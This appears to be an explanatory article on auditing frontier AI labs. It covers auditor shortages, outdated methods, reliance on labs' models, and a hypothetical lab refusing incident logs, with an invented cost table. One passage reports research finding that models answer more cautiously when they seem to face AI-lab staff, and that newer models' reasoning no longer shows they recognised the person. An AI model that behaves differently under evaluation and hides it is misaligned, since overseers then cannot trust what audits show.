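All these proposals need skilled staff, who are in short supply. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the organisations assessing frontier AI safety had only a few hundred full-time specialists. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, while Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 employees. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, had already reported complaints of a shortage in *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024).

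If 150 specialists were free to do audits, and each audit occupied ten of them for four months, they could complete 45 audits a year. Twelve companies that each released a major model every two months would need 72. The companies would also want different specialists, because Chiodo argues that an audit team can check a role in the development team only if it includes someone with matching expertise.

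If a government immediately required thorough audits of every lab, the audits would probably be rushed. It could start with the most capable labs and extend the requirement to others as more auditors qualified, though the labs would be competing to hire the people who could do this work.

The methods also go out of date. In August, researchers at Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work at AI labs. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer models' reasoning no longer shows this. An evaluator using last year's method might miss the change in behaviour completely.

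AI can do some of the auditors' work, such as reading millions of transcripts, but the best models belong to the companies under review. AVERI says that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free use of their models. An auditor who relies on free access needs fewer staff but depends more on the labs' goodwill. Paying for the computing from a common fund would avoid that dependence, which is another reason to make the fund larger than the auditors' salaries require.

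### A lab refuses to hand over its incident logs

Suppose a verifier is checking whether a lab notices and fixes its safety failures. It asks for the incident logs from the past six months, and the lab refuses on grounds of security and legal privilege. The lab expects that sharing them would cost it $40 million on average, because they describe a failure that might lead to lawsuits and a delayed release. The costs of refusing in this table are also invented:

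| | Plain contract | Rights to publish and resign | Insurer or buyer waiting for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's best response | Ask again, narrow its opinion or leave quietly | Publish the request and the refusal, or resign with a statement | Withhold the opinion that the policy or purchase requires |
| Who learns of the refusal | Possibly nobody outside the lab | Everyone | The insurer or buyer, and perhaps nobody else |
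| Cost to the lab of refusing | $1 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| Lab's likely choice | Refuse | Refuse | Share the logs |

In all three cases, the verifier should first offer to read the logs on the lab's premises, with customer names and any unfixed weaknesses redacted. If the lab's concern is really security, this may be enough. The verifier can also ask for a numbered list of incidents with dates and severity, then choose some to read in full.

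If the lab still refuses under a plain contract, the verifier has little to bargain with. It can decline to give an opinion on incidents, but the lab may keep that private or publish only the favourable parts of the report. The lab can also hire someone else next year.

A verifier with publication rights can state which logs it requested, when the lab refused and what reason the lab gave. In the example, the lab still withholds the logs, but readers know not to treat the review as evidence about incidents. Publicity would be enough if the logs were less embarrassing and sharing them would cost the lab only $10 million.

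An insurer or buyer waiting for the verifier's report has the most leverage, provided it would really refuse to go ahead without the evidence. A buyer that badly needs the model may accept the report without the logs. An insurer may even prefer not to have them. Schwarcz and Wolff note that cyber insurers sometimes avoid collecting detailed incident data because people suing their customers might obtain it. The contract should therefore require the verifier to list missing evidence in any report, so that the insurer can't quietly overlook it.

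Even $100 million wouldn't persuade a lab to hand over its logs if it knew that doing so would cost it $300 million. The verifier could then only make sure that nobody relied on a clean report. If a law forbade the lab to operate without insurance, and no insurer would cover it without the logs, refusing would cost the lab the value of its whole business.

The verifier would have had more leverage before it signed, when the lab still needed an auditor and could not yet know what the next six months of logs would contain. The signatories of the White House accord are due to hire their auditors by December 31, so evaluators negotiating with them this month can still ask for a clause that names incident logs and lets the evaluators report any refusal to share the logs.
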